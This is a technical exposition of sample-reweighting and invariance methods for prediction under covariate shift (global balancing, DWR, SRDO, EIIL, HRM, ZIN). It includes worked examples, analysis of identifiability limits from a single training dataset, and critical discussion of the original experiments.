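Ten binary inputs have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion, so few real datasets contain them all. Kuang and colleagues therefore call overlap a strong assumption and settle for approximate balance. The proof needs $S$ to be independent only of $V$, but an analyst who cannot tell $S$ from $V$ has to make every input independent of every other, which makes the weights more uneven than necessary. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues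 (2021) show that under ideal conditions, reweighting followed by regression amounts to feature selection. The next section explains which inputs it selects.

### Global balancing and its deep version

The first algorithm, Global Balancing Regression, applies covariate balancing to every input in turn. For each binary input $X_j$, it compares how often every other input equals 1 in the samples with $X_j=1$ and in those with $X_j=0$:

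$$L_{bal}(W)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\sum_{k\neq j}\Big[\tilde P(X_k=1\mid X_j=1)-\tilde P(X_k=1\mid X_j=0)\Big]^2 .$$

The algorithm then chooses weights $W$ and logistic regression coefficients $\beta$ together:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{W,\beta}\ &\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\log\!\big(1+\exp((1-2Y_i)X_i\beta)\big)\\
\text{subject to}\ & L_{bal}(W)\le\lambda_1,\quad W_i\ge 0,\quad \textstyle\sum_i W_i^2\le\lambda_2,\quad \big(\sum_i W_i-1\big)^2\le\lambda_5,\\
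&\|\beta\|_2^2\le\lambda_3,\quad \|\beta\|_1\le\lambda_4 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The objective is the ordinary logistic loss with a weight on each sample. The limit on squared weights keeps a few samples from dominating, and the condition on the sum of the weights prevents them from all being zero. The limits on $\beta$ are the usual protection against overfitting.

With many inputs, balancing every pair is hard. The deep version therefore adds an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input vector into a short code $\phi(x)$ and reconstructs the input from the code. The logistic regression uses the code instead of the raw inputs. For each input $X_j$, the balancing term sets $X_j$ to zero, encodes the rest, and compares the average code of samples with $X_j=1$ to that of samples with $X_j=0$. A further constraint limits the weighted reconstruction error.

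Training starts from random values and repeats three updates until the total loss stops falling. One update changes the sample weights by gradient descent, with each weight written as a square so that it cannot become negative. Another refits the regression with a standard solver, and the third updates the autoencoder by backpropagation. Each update keeps the other two parts fixed.

Kuang and colleagues justify the compression with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For any $n$ points, there is a map into a space of roughly $\log n$ dimensions that nearly preserves the distances between them. The lemma does not guarantee that an autoencoder learns such a map, or that balanced codes imply independent inputs.

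They also bound the effect of imperfect balance. Let $\epsilon_x$ be the weighted share of combination $x$ minus the product of its weighted marginals. For fixed weights, the bound on the expected loss grows by at most $2M\sum_x|\epsilon_x|$, where $M$ is the largest expected loss at any input. This added term depends on the distance from full independence, which $L_{bal}$ does not measure.

### Decorrelated Weighted Regression

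Global balancing as written needs binary inputs and a binary outcome. Decorrelated Weighted Regression (DWR), from *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, works with continuous ones. It replaces the comparison of frequencies with weighted covariances and the logistic loss with squared error:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{W,\beta}\ &\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\,(Y_i-X_i\beta)^2\\
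\text{subject to}\ & \sum_{j=1}^{p}\sum_{k\ne j}\widetilde{\mathrm{Cov}}(X_j,X_k)^2<\lambda_2,\quad \tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i W_i^2<\lambda_3,\quad \big(\tfrac1n\sum_i W_i-1\big)^2<\lambda_4,\\
& W_i\ge0,\quad \|\beta\|_1<\lambda_1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The algorithm starts with all weights equal to 1 and all coefficients equal to 0. It alternates between a gradient step on the weights with the coefficients fixed and a gradient step on the coefficients with the weights fixed. Each round takes time proportional to $np^2$, because it involves every pair of inputs.

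Kuang and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the product-of-marginals weights bring all the covariances to zero. Many other weights do too, because there are far more samples than pairs of inputs. DWR limits the squared weights, so among weights that remove the covariances, it favours the most even ones. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that making two inputs fully independent would require matching all their moments, that is, the averages of all products of their powers. They match only the first moments and suggest that analysts add more where needed.

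### The Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator

The third algorithm, SRDO, aims directly at the product of the marginals. Shen and colleagues designed it against the collinearity problem of the last section, where a misspecification of size $\delta$ could shift the coefficients by $\delta/\gamma$. Its steps are short:

1. Build a second dataset by drawing each column at random from the same column of the original, independently of the other columns. A new row may combine one patient's age with another's blood pressure and a third's weight.
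2. Label the new rows 1 and the real rows 0, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
3. Give each real row the weight $w(x)=p(1\mid x)/p(0\mid x)$, the classifier's odds that the row is artificial, and divide by the mean weight.
4. Fit any standard model to the weighted data.

By Bayes' rule, if the two datasets are equally large, the odds at $x$ equal the density of $x$ among the artificial rows divided by its density among the real ones. The artificial rows follow the product of the marginals, so the odds from a perfect classifier are exactly the weights given earlier. A real row that looks as if it came from the shuffled data has an unusual combination of inputs and gets a larger weight.

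For weights with mean 1, the error of the weighted coefficients is of order

$$\frac{\delta}{\tilde\gamma}+\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(x)^2]}{n}},$$

where $\tilde\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, successful weighting makes the first term ten times smaller. The second term grows with the unevenness of the weights, a cost that a later section examines.

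SRDO chooses its weights without using the outcome, whereas global balancing and DWR use it because they minimise the prediction loss over the weights and coefficients together.

### What the algorithms do to the three-variable example

The eight combinations of the three signs fall into two kinds, depending on whether $V$ equals $S_1S_2$, as it does in 90% of training cases.

| | Share of training data, per combination | Share under independence | Weight |
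|---|---|---|---|
| $V=S_1S_2$ (four combinations) | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.556 |
| $V=-S_1S_2$ (four combinations) | 0.025 | 0.125 | 5 |

In the weighted data, $V$ agrees with the product half the time, because $0.9\times0.556=0.1\times5=0.5$. The coefficient of $V$ therefore becomes $0.5-0.5=0$. The coefficients of $S_1$ and $S_2$ stay at 1, so weighting gives the linear model without $V$ from the last section, which has the same error in every environment.

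Global balancing and DWR don't find these weights, because every pair of inputs is independent before weighting. Half of the cases with $S_1=+1$ have $V=+1$, and so do half of the cases with $S_1=-1$. The same is true of $S_2$ and $V$, and of $S_1$ and $S_2$. With equal weights, $L_{bal}$ and all the covariances are therefore zero. The limits on squared weights also favour equal weights, so if an analyst chooses the weights before fitting the regression, $V$ keeps its coefficient of 0.8. But the inputs are not fully independent under equal weights, because the distance from full independence, $\sum_x|\epsilon_x|$, is $8\times0.1=0.8$. Proposition 3 still holds, since it guarantees only that some weights with zero imbalance make the inputs independent, not that all such weights do.

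Choosing weights and coefficients together, as DWR does, can make the problem worse. If every disagreeing case gets a weight of 0 and every agreeing case a weight of 10/9, the covariances are still zero, the mean weight is 1, and the mean squared weight is only 1.11. The coefficients 1, 1 and 1 fit the remaining cases perfectly, so the weighted loss falls from 0.36 to 0. This is the best solution of the joint problem unless the limits on the weights and coefficients exclude it. It removes the cases that show $V$ is unreliable and raises its coefficient from 0.8 to 1. In an environment with 10% agreement, the error would be 3.6 instead of 2.92.

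SRDO can find the right weights only if its classifier can represent the three-way product $S_1S_2V$. Shuffling the columns makes all eight combinations equally common, so a row with $V=S_1S_2$ has odds of $0.5/0.9=0.556$ of being artificial, and any other row has odds of $0.5/0.1=5$. These odds are the weights in the table. A logistic regression on the three inputs would give every row a probability of one half, and hence the same weight, because each input has the same mean in both datasets. Adding the products of two inputs would not help, because their means also match. A neural network can represent the three-way product, but it still has to learn it from the data.

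### Pairwise and mutual independence

Inputs are *pairwise independent* if every two of them are independent, and *mutually independent* if the probability of every combination of values is the product of the separate probabilities. Mutual independence implies pairwise independence, but not the other way round. In the example, $V$ is independent of $S_1$ and of $S_2$ separately, but the two together predict it correctly 90% of the time. The proof at the start of this section requires $V$ to be independent of all the stable variables together.

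This problem is well known in experimental design. Pashley and Bind (2019), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, describe an experiment with three two-level treatments that uses only four of the eight combinations, those in which the third treatment equals the product of the first two. Any two columns of the design are orthogonal, but the estimated effect of the third treatment is the sum of its own effect and the interaction between the other two, and the data cannot separate the two. If $V$ always equalled $S_1S_2$ in the three-variable example, the estimate would likewise be $0+1=1$, and no weights could change it. In the example as given, weighting can help only because the other four combinations make up 10% of the training data.

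For continuous inputs, zero covariance does not even ensure pairwise independence. If $S_1$ is standard normal and $V=S_1^2-1$, their covariance is zero although $S_1$ determines $V$. A linear model that omits $S_1^2$ will use $V$ in its place, and DWR on the raw inputs will not prevent this because the covariance is already zero. Including powers of single inputs among the covariances would fix this case. The three-variable example also requires products of different inputs, because all moments of every pair already match those under independence. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* that DWR removes linear correlations between pairs, while SRDO can also weaken nonlinear dependence.

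*Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses the gap in global balancing by generalising the balancing loss to compare each input with products of $k$ others. In the three-variable example, both stable variables are $+1$ in 45% of the cases with $V=+1$ but in only 5% of those with $V=-1$, so the loss with $k=2$ is no longer zero. However, the number of conditions rises quickly. With 100 inputs, there are 485,100 ways to pair one input with a product of two others.

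Their algorithm selects training samples instead of weighting them. It starts from a fractional factorial design, a list of input combinations in which the inputs and their lower-order products are orthogonal, and picks samples that match the rows. The design in their tests has 128 rows. If the data contain a match for every row, the selected samples balance each input against the other inputs and against pairs and triples of them. When some rows have no match, the algorithm rearranges the columns of the design and keeps the best version it finds.

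In a simulation with ten binary inputs and an omitted product $S_1S_2$, global balancing removed the correlation between the unstable variable and the stable ones, but the unstable variable was still correlated with the product and the outcome. Matching removed those correlations too. It kept at most 128 of the 2,000 samples, and the model trained on them predicted more accurately across test environments.

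### The original experiments

In their inventors' tests, all three algorithms did better than ordinary training when the test data differed strongly from the training data. What these results mean depends heavily on how the researchers built the test environments.

To test global balancing, Kuang and colleagues simulated 1,000 to 4,000 samples with 20 to 80 binary inputs, 40% of them stable, and an outcome that depended on single stable variables and on products of two. They created environments by biased selection. In one series, they kept a sample with probability $r$ if its unstable variables matched the outcome and with probability $1-r$ otherwise. Training used $r$ of 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85, and testing used a range of values. The errors of global balancing varied less across test environments than those of logistic regression, and the deep version was more stable and more accurate than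 either. Selecting on the outcome makes $V$ informative about $Y$ even when $S$ is known, so this series violates the assumption behind the proof, as Kuang and colleagues point out. In a second series, they selected on a function of the stable variables instead, which satisfies the assumption, and the methods ranked the same.

Kuang and colleagues took their real data from a handbag advertisement on WeChat, which 14,891 users liked and 93,108 disliked. They trained on users in their twenties and tested on four age groups. The deep version did about as well as the alternatives on users in their twenties and had the lowest error in the three older groups. But its error varied more across the age groups than the baselines' error did. The researchers attribute this to differences in how often each group liked the advertisement. When they resampled the test data so that 13.8% of every group liked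 it, the deep version was the most stable. This resampling used the test labels to remove the label shift, so the favourable result applies only to the shift in the inputs that remained.

The DWR simulation fits its theory more closely. Kuang and colleagues drew normally distributed inputs, half of them stable, and let the outcome depend linearly on the stable ones plus the product $S_1S_2S_3$, which the fitted models omit. They then kept each sample with a probability that fell as an unstable variable moved away from the expected outcome $f(S)$. At a training bias of $r=1.7$, a sample in which the two differ by 1 is kept with probability $1.7^{-5}$, or 7%. Negative values of $r$ make the variable track $-f(S)$ instead. The test environments ranged from $r=-3$ to $r=3$, excluding values between $-1$ and 1, so in many of them the misleading correlation had the opposite sign from training.

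Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on ten normally distributed inputs in five correlated pairs. They trained at one correlation $\rho$ and tested at others. The table gives the average root-mean-square error over the test environments, with the standard deviation across those environments in brackets. All the DWR rows use 2,000 training samples.

| Training setting | Least squares | With weights |
|---|---|---|
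| DWR, 10 inputs, $r=1.5$ | 0.486 (0.058) | 0.476 (0.010) |
| DWR, 10 inputs, $r=2.0$ | 0.568 (0.144) | 0.476 (0.008) |
| DWR, 40 inputs, $r=1.5$ | 0.532 (0.138) | 0.490 (0.073) |
| SRDO, $\rho=0.5$, 1,000 samples | 1.173 (0.047) | 1.141 (0.027) |
| SRDO, $\rho=0.9$, 1,000 samples | 1.476 (0.213) | 1.225 (0.065) |
| SRDO, $\rho=0.9$, 500 samples | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.385 (0.126) |
| SRDO, $\rho=0.9$, 10,000 samples | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.269 (0.093) |

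With ten inputs, DWR mainly improves stability. Its average error hardly changes as the training bias grows, while that of least squares rises. Lasso and ridge regression, which shrink the coefficients, do slightly worse than least squares. With 40 inputs the benefit of DWR is smaller, and the total error in the coefficients of the unstable variables falls only from 0.661 to 0.606.

DWR was less accurate than least squares in test environments with $r$ above 1.3, where the unstable variable still behaves much as it did in training. It was much more accurate with $r$ below $-1.3$, where the variable's relationship to the outcome is reversed. The averages therefore depend on how many reversed environments the researchers include, and least squares would have had the better average on a test set made up mostly of environments like the training one.

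DWR did well here even though it balances only first moments and the models omit a three-way product. The selection links the unstable variable to $f(S)$ as a whole, including its linear part, which creates pairwise correlations that the weights can remove. Kuang and colleagues observed that the correlation between the unstable variable and the omitted product also fell considerably in the weighted data. They do not prove that weighting has this effect, and the three-variable example shows that it need not.

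SRDO helped more as the correlation in the training data grew. With 500 samples, it did not reduce average error, and its coefficients were further from the target than those of least squares, with a total error of 3.421 compared with 3.241. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the extra variance from weighting.

In this simulation, the misspecification that Shen and colleagues add to the outcome is $Xv$, where $v$ is the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. This term is linear in the inputs, so the outcome is $X(\bar\beta+v)$ plus noise, and least squares should converge to $\bar\beta+v$ under any weights that depend only on the inputs. The published formula therefore does not explain why SRDO came closer to $\bar\beta$ even with 10,000 samples. The DWR simulation is better evidence that weighting corrects misspecification, because its omitted term is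 nonlinear.

On real data, reweighting again helped far from the training distribution and helped little or not at all near it. Kuang and colleagues tested DWR by predicting particulate air pollution from temperature, humidity, pressure and wind in ten American states, after training on one state. DWR did worse than the baselines in states whose average weather was close to that of the training state, and better in distant ones. However, they chose the settings using data from four of the ten test states. The experiment therefore used labelled data from several environments, which a developer with a single dataset would not have.

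Shen and colleagues predicted house prices in King County, Washington, from 16 inputs. They trained on houses built from 1900 to 1919 and tested on six construction periods up to 2015. SRDO did about as well as the baselines in the first two periods and clearly better in the last four, and it had the lowest average error. One input is the year of construction, so a linear model has to extrapolate on that input for every later period. Part of SRDO's advantage may come from a less harmful coefficient on it. On the WeChat data, which they split into five age groups, the improvement was moderate, and Shen and colleagues suggest this is because the inputs were less collinear than in the housing data.

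The DWR and SRDO experiments compare weighted linear models only with other linear models, not with regressions that include product terms or with other flexible methods. In the DWR simulation, every baseline omits $S_1S_2S_3$. Ten inputs have only 120 three-way products, and 2,000 samples might well have been enough to find the right one.

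## Which variables count as stable, and what one dataset cannot show

The last section proved that perfect independence weights remove the unstable variables from a linear regression, but the proof took the split between stable and unstable variables as given. Xu and colleagues define that split using only the training distribution, so we can say exactly which inputs the weights select.

### The minimal stable variable set

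A *stable variable set* is any subset $S$ of the inputs that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$$

in the training distribution. For anyone who knows $S$, the remaining inputs do not change the expected outcome. The full set of inputs always qualifies. A *minimal stable variable set* is a stable set with no smaller stable set inside it. In the three-variable example it is $\{S_1,S_2\}$.

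The definition involves only one environment. But under covariate shift, a set of variables that gives the expected outcome in training also gives it in the test environment, provided that every combination of inputs in the test data can occur in training.

Xu and colleagues prove that there is only one minimal stable set if the training distribution has overlap. If two different sets are both stable, the expected outcome does not change when we vary the inputs outside the first set, or when we vary those outside the second. With overlap, we can make these changes one after the other without reaching an impossible combination. The expected outcome therefore depends only on the inputs that the two sets share, so the shared inputs also form a stable set, and the two original sets cannot both be minimal. Without overlap, there can be more than one minimal stable set. If $V$ always equalled $S_1S_2$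 in the three-variable example, any two of the three inputs would determine the third, and there would be three minimal stable sets.

Choosing the smallest stable set over the full set of inputs helps only when data are limited or the model is misspecified.

### What the weights select

Xu and colleagues prove that, with an infinite sample and finite relevant second moments, any perfect independence weights give a coefficient of zero to every input outside the minimal stable set. This is because, in the weighted data, such an input is independent of everything that determines the expected outcome.

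Their result for members of the set is weaker. For each member, *some* independence weights give it a nonzero coefficient, but an algorithm may find others that do not. Suppose that $Y=S_1S_2$, where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent fair signs. Both inputs are needed to predict $Y$, yet each has zero covariance with it, so a linear regression gives both a coefficient of zero. Weights that make each input $+1$ in 75% of the data, while keeping the two independent, would give each a coefficient of 0.5 in a regression with an intercept.

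Xu and colleagues call such failures very rare. Coefficients of exactly zero probably are rare, but in a finite sample the method can also miss a variable whose coefficient is close to zero. Suppose the risk of death is lowest at 75 heartbeats a minute and rises equally above and below that rate. If patients' heart rates are spread evenly around 75, heart rate will have almost no linear relation with death.

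The guarantee also requires accurate weights. In the finite-sample bound of Xu and colleagues, one part of the error shrinks as the sample grows, but another part depends on the squared error of the learned weights and disappears only if the weights become accurate.

The researchers tested the selection on 10,000 simulated samples with ten inputs, five of them stable. Each method ranked the inputs, and the researchers trained a neural network on its top five. DWR and SRDO, the two weighted regressions from the last section, found the stable inputs more reliably than lasso, random forests and several other standard selection methods, and the resulting networks had lower and steadier errors across environments. When the outcome was a complicated nonlinear function and the training bias was strong, SRDO still did well but DWR did not. But the researchers gave every method the correct number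 of inputs to keep, which a developer would not know.

The theory covers squared error and, for binary outcomes, cross-entropy, because the expected outcome is the best prediction under both. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which may depend on inputs that don't affect the expected outcome. With three or more classes, a single expected value does not describe the outcome.

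### Inputs that affect only the spread

The *Markov boundary* of $Y$ is the smallest set of inputs that makes $Y$ independent of all the others. It preserves the whole distribution of the outcome, while the minimal stable set preserves only its mean. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two independent, normally distributed inputs and

$$Y=f(X_1)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\,g(X_2)^2\big).$$

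Here $X_2$ affects the spread of $Y$ but not its average, so the minimal stable set is $\{X_1\}$, while the Markov boundary is $\{X_1,X_2\}$. If $Y$ were the length of a hospital stay, a hospital could ignore $X_2$ when forecasting the average stay but would need it to plan enough beds for a bad week.

When overlap holds, the minimal stable set is contained in the Markov boundary. For a binary outcome the two are the same, because the mean of a binary variable determines its whole distribution. Searching for the Markov boundary usually involves conditional independence tests, which are unreliable, and Xu and colleagues present the minimal stable set as easier to find.

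### Stable variables and causes

A stable variable is not necessarily a cause of $Y$. Xu and colleagues show that the minimal stable set consists of the direct causes of $Y$ when $Y=f(S)+\varepsilon$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of all the inputs. This condition fails if one of the inputs is an effect of $Y$, because that input carries information about $\varepsilon$.

Let $C$ be a cause and $D$ an effect of the outcome:

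$$Y=C+\varepsilon,\qquad D=Y+\eta,$$

where $C$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, all normally distributed. The best prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid C,D]=\tfrac12\,C+\tfrac12\,D,$$

so $D$ belongs to the minimal stable set. Using both inputs gives a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for $C$ alone. If the effect later reverses, so that $D=-Y+\eta$, the error of the model with both inputs rises to 3.5, while that of the model with $C$ alone stays at 1.

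Independence weights cannot prevent this. The expected outcome is exactly linear in $C$ and $D$, so weights that depend only on the inputs leave both coefficients at one half. The reversal also changes $p(y\mid x)$, so it is not a covariate shift and the theorems of Xu and colleagues do not apply.

Fever is an effect of influenza. In the first section's example, 80% of influenza patients had a fever, and a patient with a fever had a 30% chance of influenza. If most people started taking fever-reducing drugs at the first sign of influenza, and only 40% of influenza patients still had a fever, that chance would fall to 17%. A developer who expects such a change may want to leave fever out of the model. If the link between influenza and fever stays the same, leaving it out only makes the predictions worse.

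Labelled data from several environments can separate causes from effects. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, calls a set of inputs invariant if the distribution of $Y$ given that set is the same in every environment, and assumes that the mechanism producing $Y$ from its causes never changes. Two further conditions are that the distribution of $Y$ given a set changes across environments whenever the set includes a direct or indirect effect of $Y$, and whenever it omits a direct cause. Under these conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of $Y$ and none of its effects, so the smallest invariant set consists of the direct causes.

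With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so every set of variables is invariant, including the empty one. The search is still hard with several environments. In Patel's experiments, two natural designs for the statistical test rejected truly invariant sets in 49% and 100% of trials, when the intended rate was 5%.

### Coloured digits are not a covariate shift

Researchers often test methods for handling misleading correlations on a coloured version of a standard set of handwritten digits. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) describes the usual set-up. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but the designers flip 25% of the labels at random. They then colour the digits so that colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in another and only 10% in the test data.

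The designers assign the colour after flipping the label, so colour is an effect of the outcome. In the pooled training data, if shape and colour both point to class 1, the label is 1 with a probability of

$$\frac{0.75\times0.85}{0.75\times0.85+0.25\times0.15}=94\%.$$

In the test data the same picture has a probability of 25%. The distribution of $Y$ given $X$ has changed, which violates the covariate-shift assumption. Colour helps predict the noisy label and belongs to the minimal stable set, so independence weights should keep it. A poor result on this test would not be evidence against their theory, nor would the theory explain a good one.

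The label noise causes this. Without it, shape would determine the label, colour would add no further information, and changing the colours would be a pure covariate shift. Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, is closer to that case, because the bird determines the label whatever the background.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Could a cleverer method learn from one dataset that colour is unreliable? Suppose that $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Two features, $A$ and $B$, each agree with $Y$ in 90% of training cases, independently of each other given $Y$. In the first world, $A$ agrees with $Y$ in only 10% of test cases, while $B$ still agrees in 90%. In the second world, $B$ reverses and $A$ stays the same. The argument has three premises:

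1. The training data have the same distribution in both worlds.
2. A procedure that uses only the training data produces the same model in both worlds, or the same random mixture of models if it involves chance.
3. No model predicts well in both worlds.

The first premise is true by construction, and the second follows from it. The third can be checked by separating the test cases where the features agree with each other from those where they don't.

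| Test cases | Share of cases | First world ($A$ reverses) | Second world ($B$ reverses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ agree | 18% | either label equally likely | either label equally likely |
| $A$ and $B$ disagree | 82% | $B$ is right 98.8% of the time | $A$ is right 98.8% of the time |

When the features agree, every prediction is right half the time. When they disagree, whatever accuracy a model gains in one world by relying on one feature, it loses in the other. The accuracies of any model in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%. For example, a model that follows $B$ scores 90% and 10%. No procedure can guarantee more than the 50% accuracy of a coin toss, even with more data or computing power.

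Independence weights don't help here either. The expected outcome is $0.488\,(A+B)$, which is linear, so a regression gives both features the same coefficient with or without weights.

The argument is consistent with the theorems of Xu and colleagues. When both features are $+1$, the probability that $Y=+1$ falls from 98.8% in training to 50% in either test world, so assuming covariate shift rules out both worlds. But the training data cannot test that assumption, because they would look the same if it were false. A developer who knows that $A$ is the background of a photograph and $B$ is the animal can also choose correctly, but that knowledge does not come from the data.

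Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example in which the training data come from two environments, but nobody recorded which sample came from which. In one world, shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases in both environments, while colour agrees in 80% of cases in one and 90% in the other. In a second world, colour agrees in 85% of cases in both environments, while shape agrees in 80% and 70%. Both worlds produce the same joint distribution when the two environments are pooled. With environment labels, a learner could see which feature's link to the label stays constant. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for a joint distribution that involves spurious features, another process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features.

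Environment labels help only if the environments differ in the right way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a linear model in which the outcome generates the spurious features. If the strength of that link is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant part. In their simulations, making the environments more different raised the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, increasing the sample size tenfold raised it from 70% to 100%. Two environments may also be too few. In an example from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two feature sets are invariant across the first two environments, and a third is needed to determine which set to keep.

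### Inferring environments from the data

If the environment labels are missing, one can try to reconstruct them. The method of Creager and colleagues, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ordinary training.
2. Keep this model fixed and divide the samples into two environments so that the relation between its output and the label differs as much as possible between them.
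3. Train a new model that treats these as real environments. One option is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

If the reference model relies only on the misleading feature, the most revealing split puts the samples whose label matches that feature into one environment and the rest into the other. The feature then predicts opposite labels in the two environments, so the new model learns to ignore it.

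EIIL worked well on coloured digits. Ordinary training reached 13.8% accuracy on the test data, IRM with the true environment labels reached 65.5%, and EIIL reached 68.4% without them. Label noise limits a model using only shape to 75%. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method that was given the group labels. Average accuracy barely fell, from 97.3% to 96.9%. Creager and colleagues warn that these results are optimistic, because they reused settings that earlier researchers had tuned with some validation data.

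EIIL assumes that a model trained in the ordinary way will rely on the misleading feature. With less than 10% label noise, shape predicts the label better than colour, so the reference model relies on shape and EIIL fails. Lin and colleagues tested the same assumption by swapping the two features' roles in the coloured digits, so that colour is the stable feature and the relation between shape and label reverses in the test data. *Learning from failure*, another method that needs no environment labels, gives more weight to samples that a biased model gets wrong. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

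| Method | Environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failure | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary training on the stable feature only | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |

In both datasets, colour is the better predictor during training. Ordinary training produces a model that relies on colour and EIIL produces one that does not, so each method succeeds on one dataset and fails on the other. Only IRM, which uses the environment labels, does well on both.

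In *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) infer environments without a fixed reference model. Their motivating example is a set of cat and dog photographs in two labelled training environments. In both, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, but the photographers' signatures that appear with cats in one environment appear with dogs in the other. Comparing the environments shows that the signatures are unreliable, but not that the background is. Splitting each environment into common and rare combinations of animal and background would show that the background is unreliable too.

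Their algorithm, HRM, starts with all inputs classed as unstable and looks for such splits by alternating between two tasks. First, it fits several regressions of $Y$ on the unstable inputs and assigns each sample to one of them with a probability that depends on how well the regression fits. Then it treats the resulting clusters as environments and selects the inputs whose relation with $Y$ is the same in all of them. It uses the other inputs as the unstable ones when it repeats the first task.

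Liu and colleagues state that the problem cannot be solved without prior knowledge or structural assumptions. They assume that the stable features determine $Y$ up to noise independent of all the inputs, and that the other features' relationships with $Y$ can vary arbitrarily. The first assumption rules out inputs that are effects of $Y$, so it fails in both worlds of the example and in the coloured digits. HRM scored about 50% when Lin and colleagues ran it on simulated two-class data whose spurious feature was an effect of the label.

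### Creating environments with random weights

A different approach creates several environments from a single one. He, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting*, object that inferring environments may do harm if the data come from only one. Their method draws random weights that depend only on the inputs and treats each weighted dataset as an environment. The weights change how the inputs relate to one another but leave $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged. A penalty then makes the model favour inputs whose coefficients are similar in all these environments. The algorithm draws new weights at every training step to keep a few unlucky draws from distorting the penalty.

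The three-variable example shows why this can work. Suppose one set of weights makes $V$ agree with $S_1S_2$ in 70% of cases and another makes them agree in 95%, with everything else balanced. The coefficient of $V$ is 0.4 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, while the coefficients of $S_1$ and $S_2$ are 1 in both. We can tell from this change that $V$ is standing in for the missing product.

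He and colleagues prove that, in a linear regression with one stable and one unstable variable, the unstable variable's coefficient varies more. However, they assume that the weights leave the second moments of the inputs unchanged, and that the omitted term's correlation with the unstable variable varies more than its correlation with the stable one. The second assumption is very close to the conclusion. They argue that practitioners need not design the weights to meet these conditions exactly, and support this with experiments.

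In one simulation with ten inputs, ordinary training had an average squared error of 0.58 over ten test environments and 1.15 in the worst one. The two versions of random weighting had average errors of about 0.42 and worst errors of 0.59 and 0.62. EIIL was next best, with an average of 0.48 and a worst error of 0.64, while DWR and SRDO averaged 0.52 and 0.59. With 30 inputs, EIIL and random weighting had nearly the same errors.

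In these simulations the stable variables generate the unstable ones, so no input is an effect of $Y$. The method cannot detect an input that is. In the example with $C$ and $D$, every set of weights gives both inputs a coefficient of one half, so $D$ looks perfectly stable. The same is true of $A$ and $B$ in the two-world example. Random weights reveal which variables a misspecified model uses as substitutes, but not which relationships will no longer hold in a future environment.

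### What extra information is enough

Lin and colleagues ask what a developer would need to record in addition to $X$ and $Y$. Their method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place of each observation. A function of $Z$ assigns the samples to $K$ environments, and the method solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\ldots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

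$\Phi$ selects the features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is one trained only for environment $k$. $R$ is the average loss on all the data, and $R_k$ is the contribution of environment $k$. The bracket measures how much a separate classifier would improve on the shared one. The assignment $\rho$ maximizes this improvement, while $\Phi$ keeps it small by excluding features whose link to the outcome varies across environments.

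Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant features $X_v$ under two conditions, together with some assumptions about the model family and the features. Write $H(Y\mid\cdot)$ for the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains when the quantities after the bar are known:

- $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every assignment $\rho$. Once the invariant features are known, the environment gives no further information about $Y$.
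- For every spurious feature $X_s^k$, some assignment makes $H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))$ smaller than $H(Y\mid X_s^k)$ by at least a fixed amount, so the link between that feature and $Y$ visibly changes.

Both conditions are also necessary for ZIN to succeed in general. The method rejects some invariant features if the first fails and keeps some spurious ones if the second fails. An assignment that can depend freely on $Y$, or on $X$ and $Y$ together, violates the first condition because it can sort the samples by their labels. EIIL violates it by giving each sample its own weight, so its success on the coloured digits comes from the reference model's reliance on colour and is not guaranteed in general.

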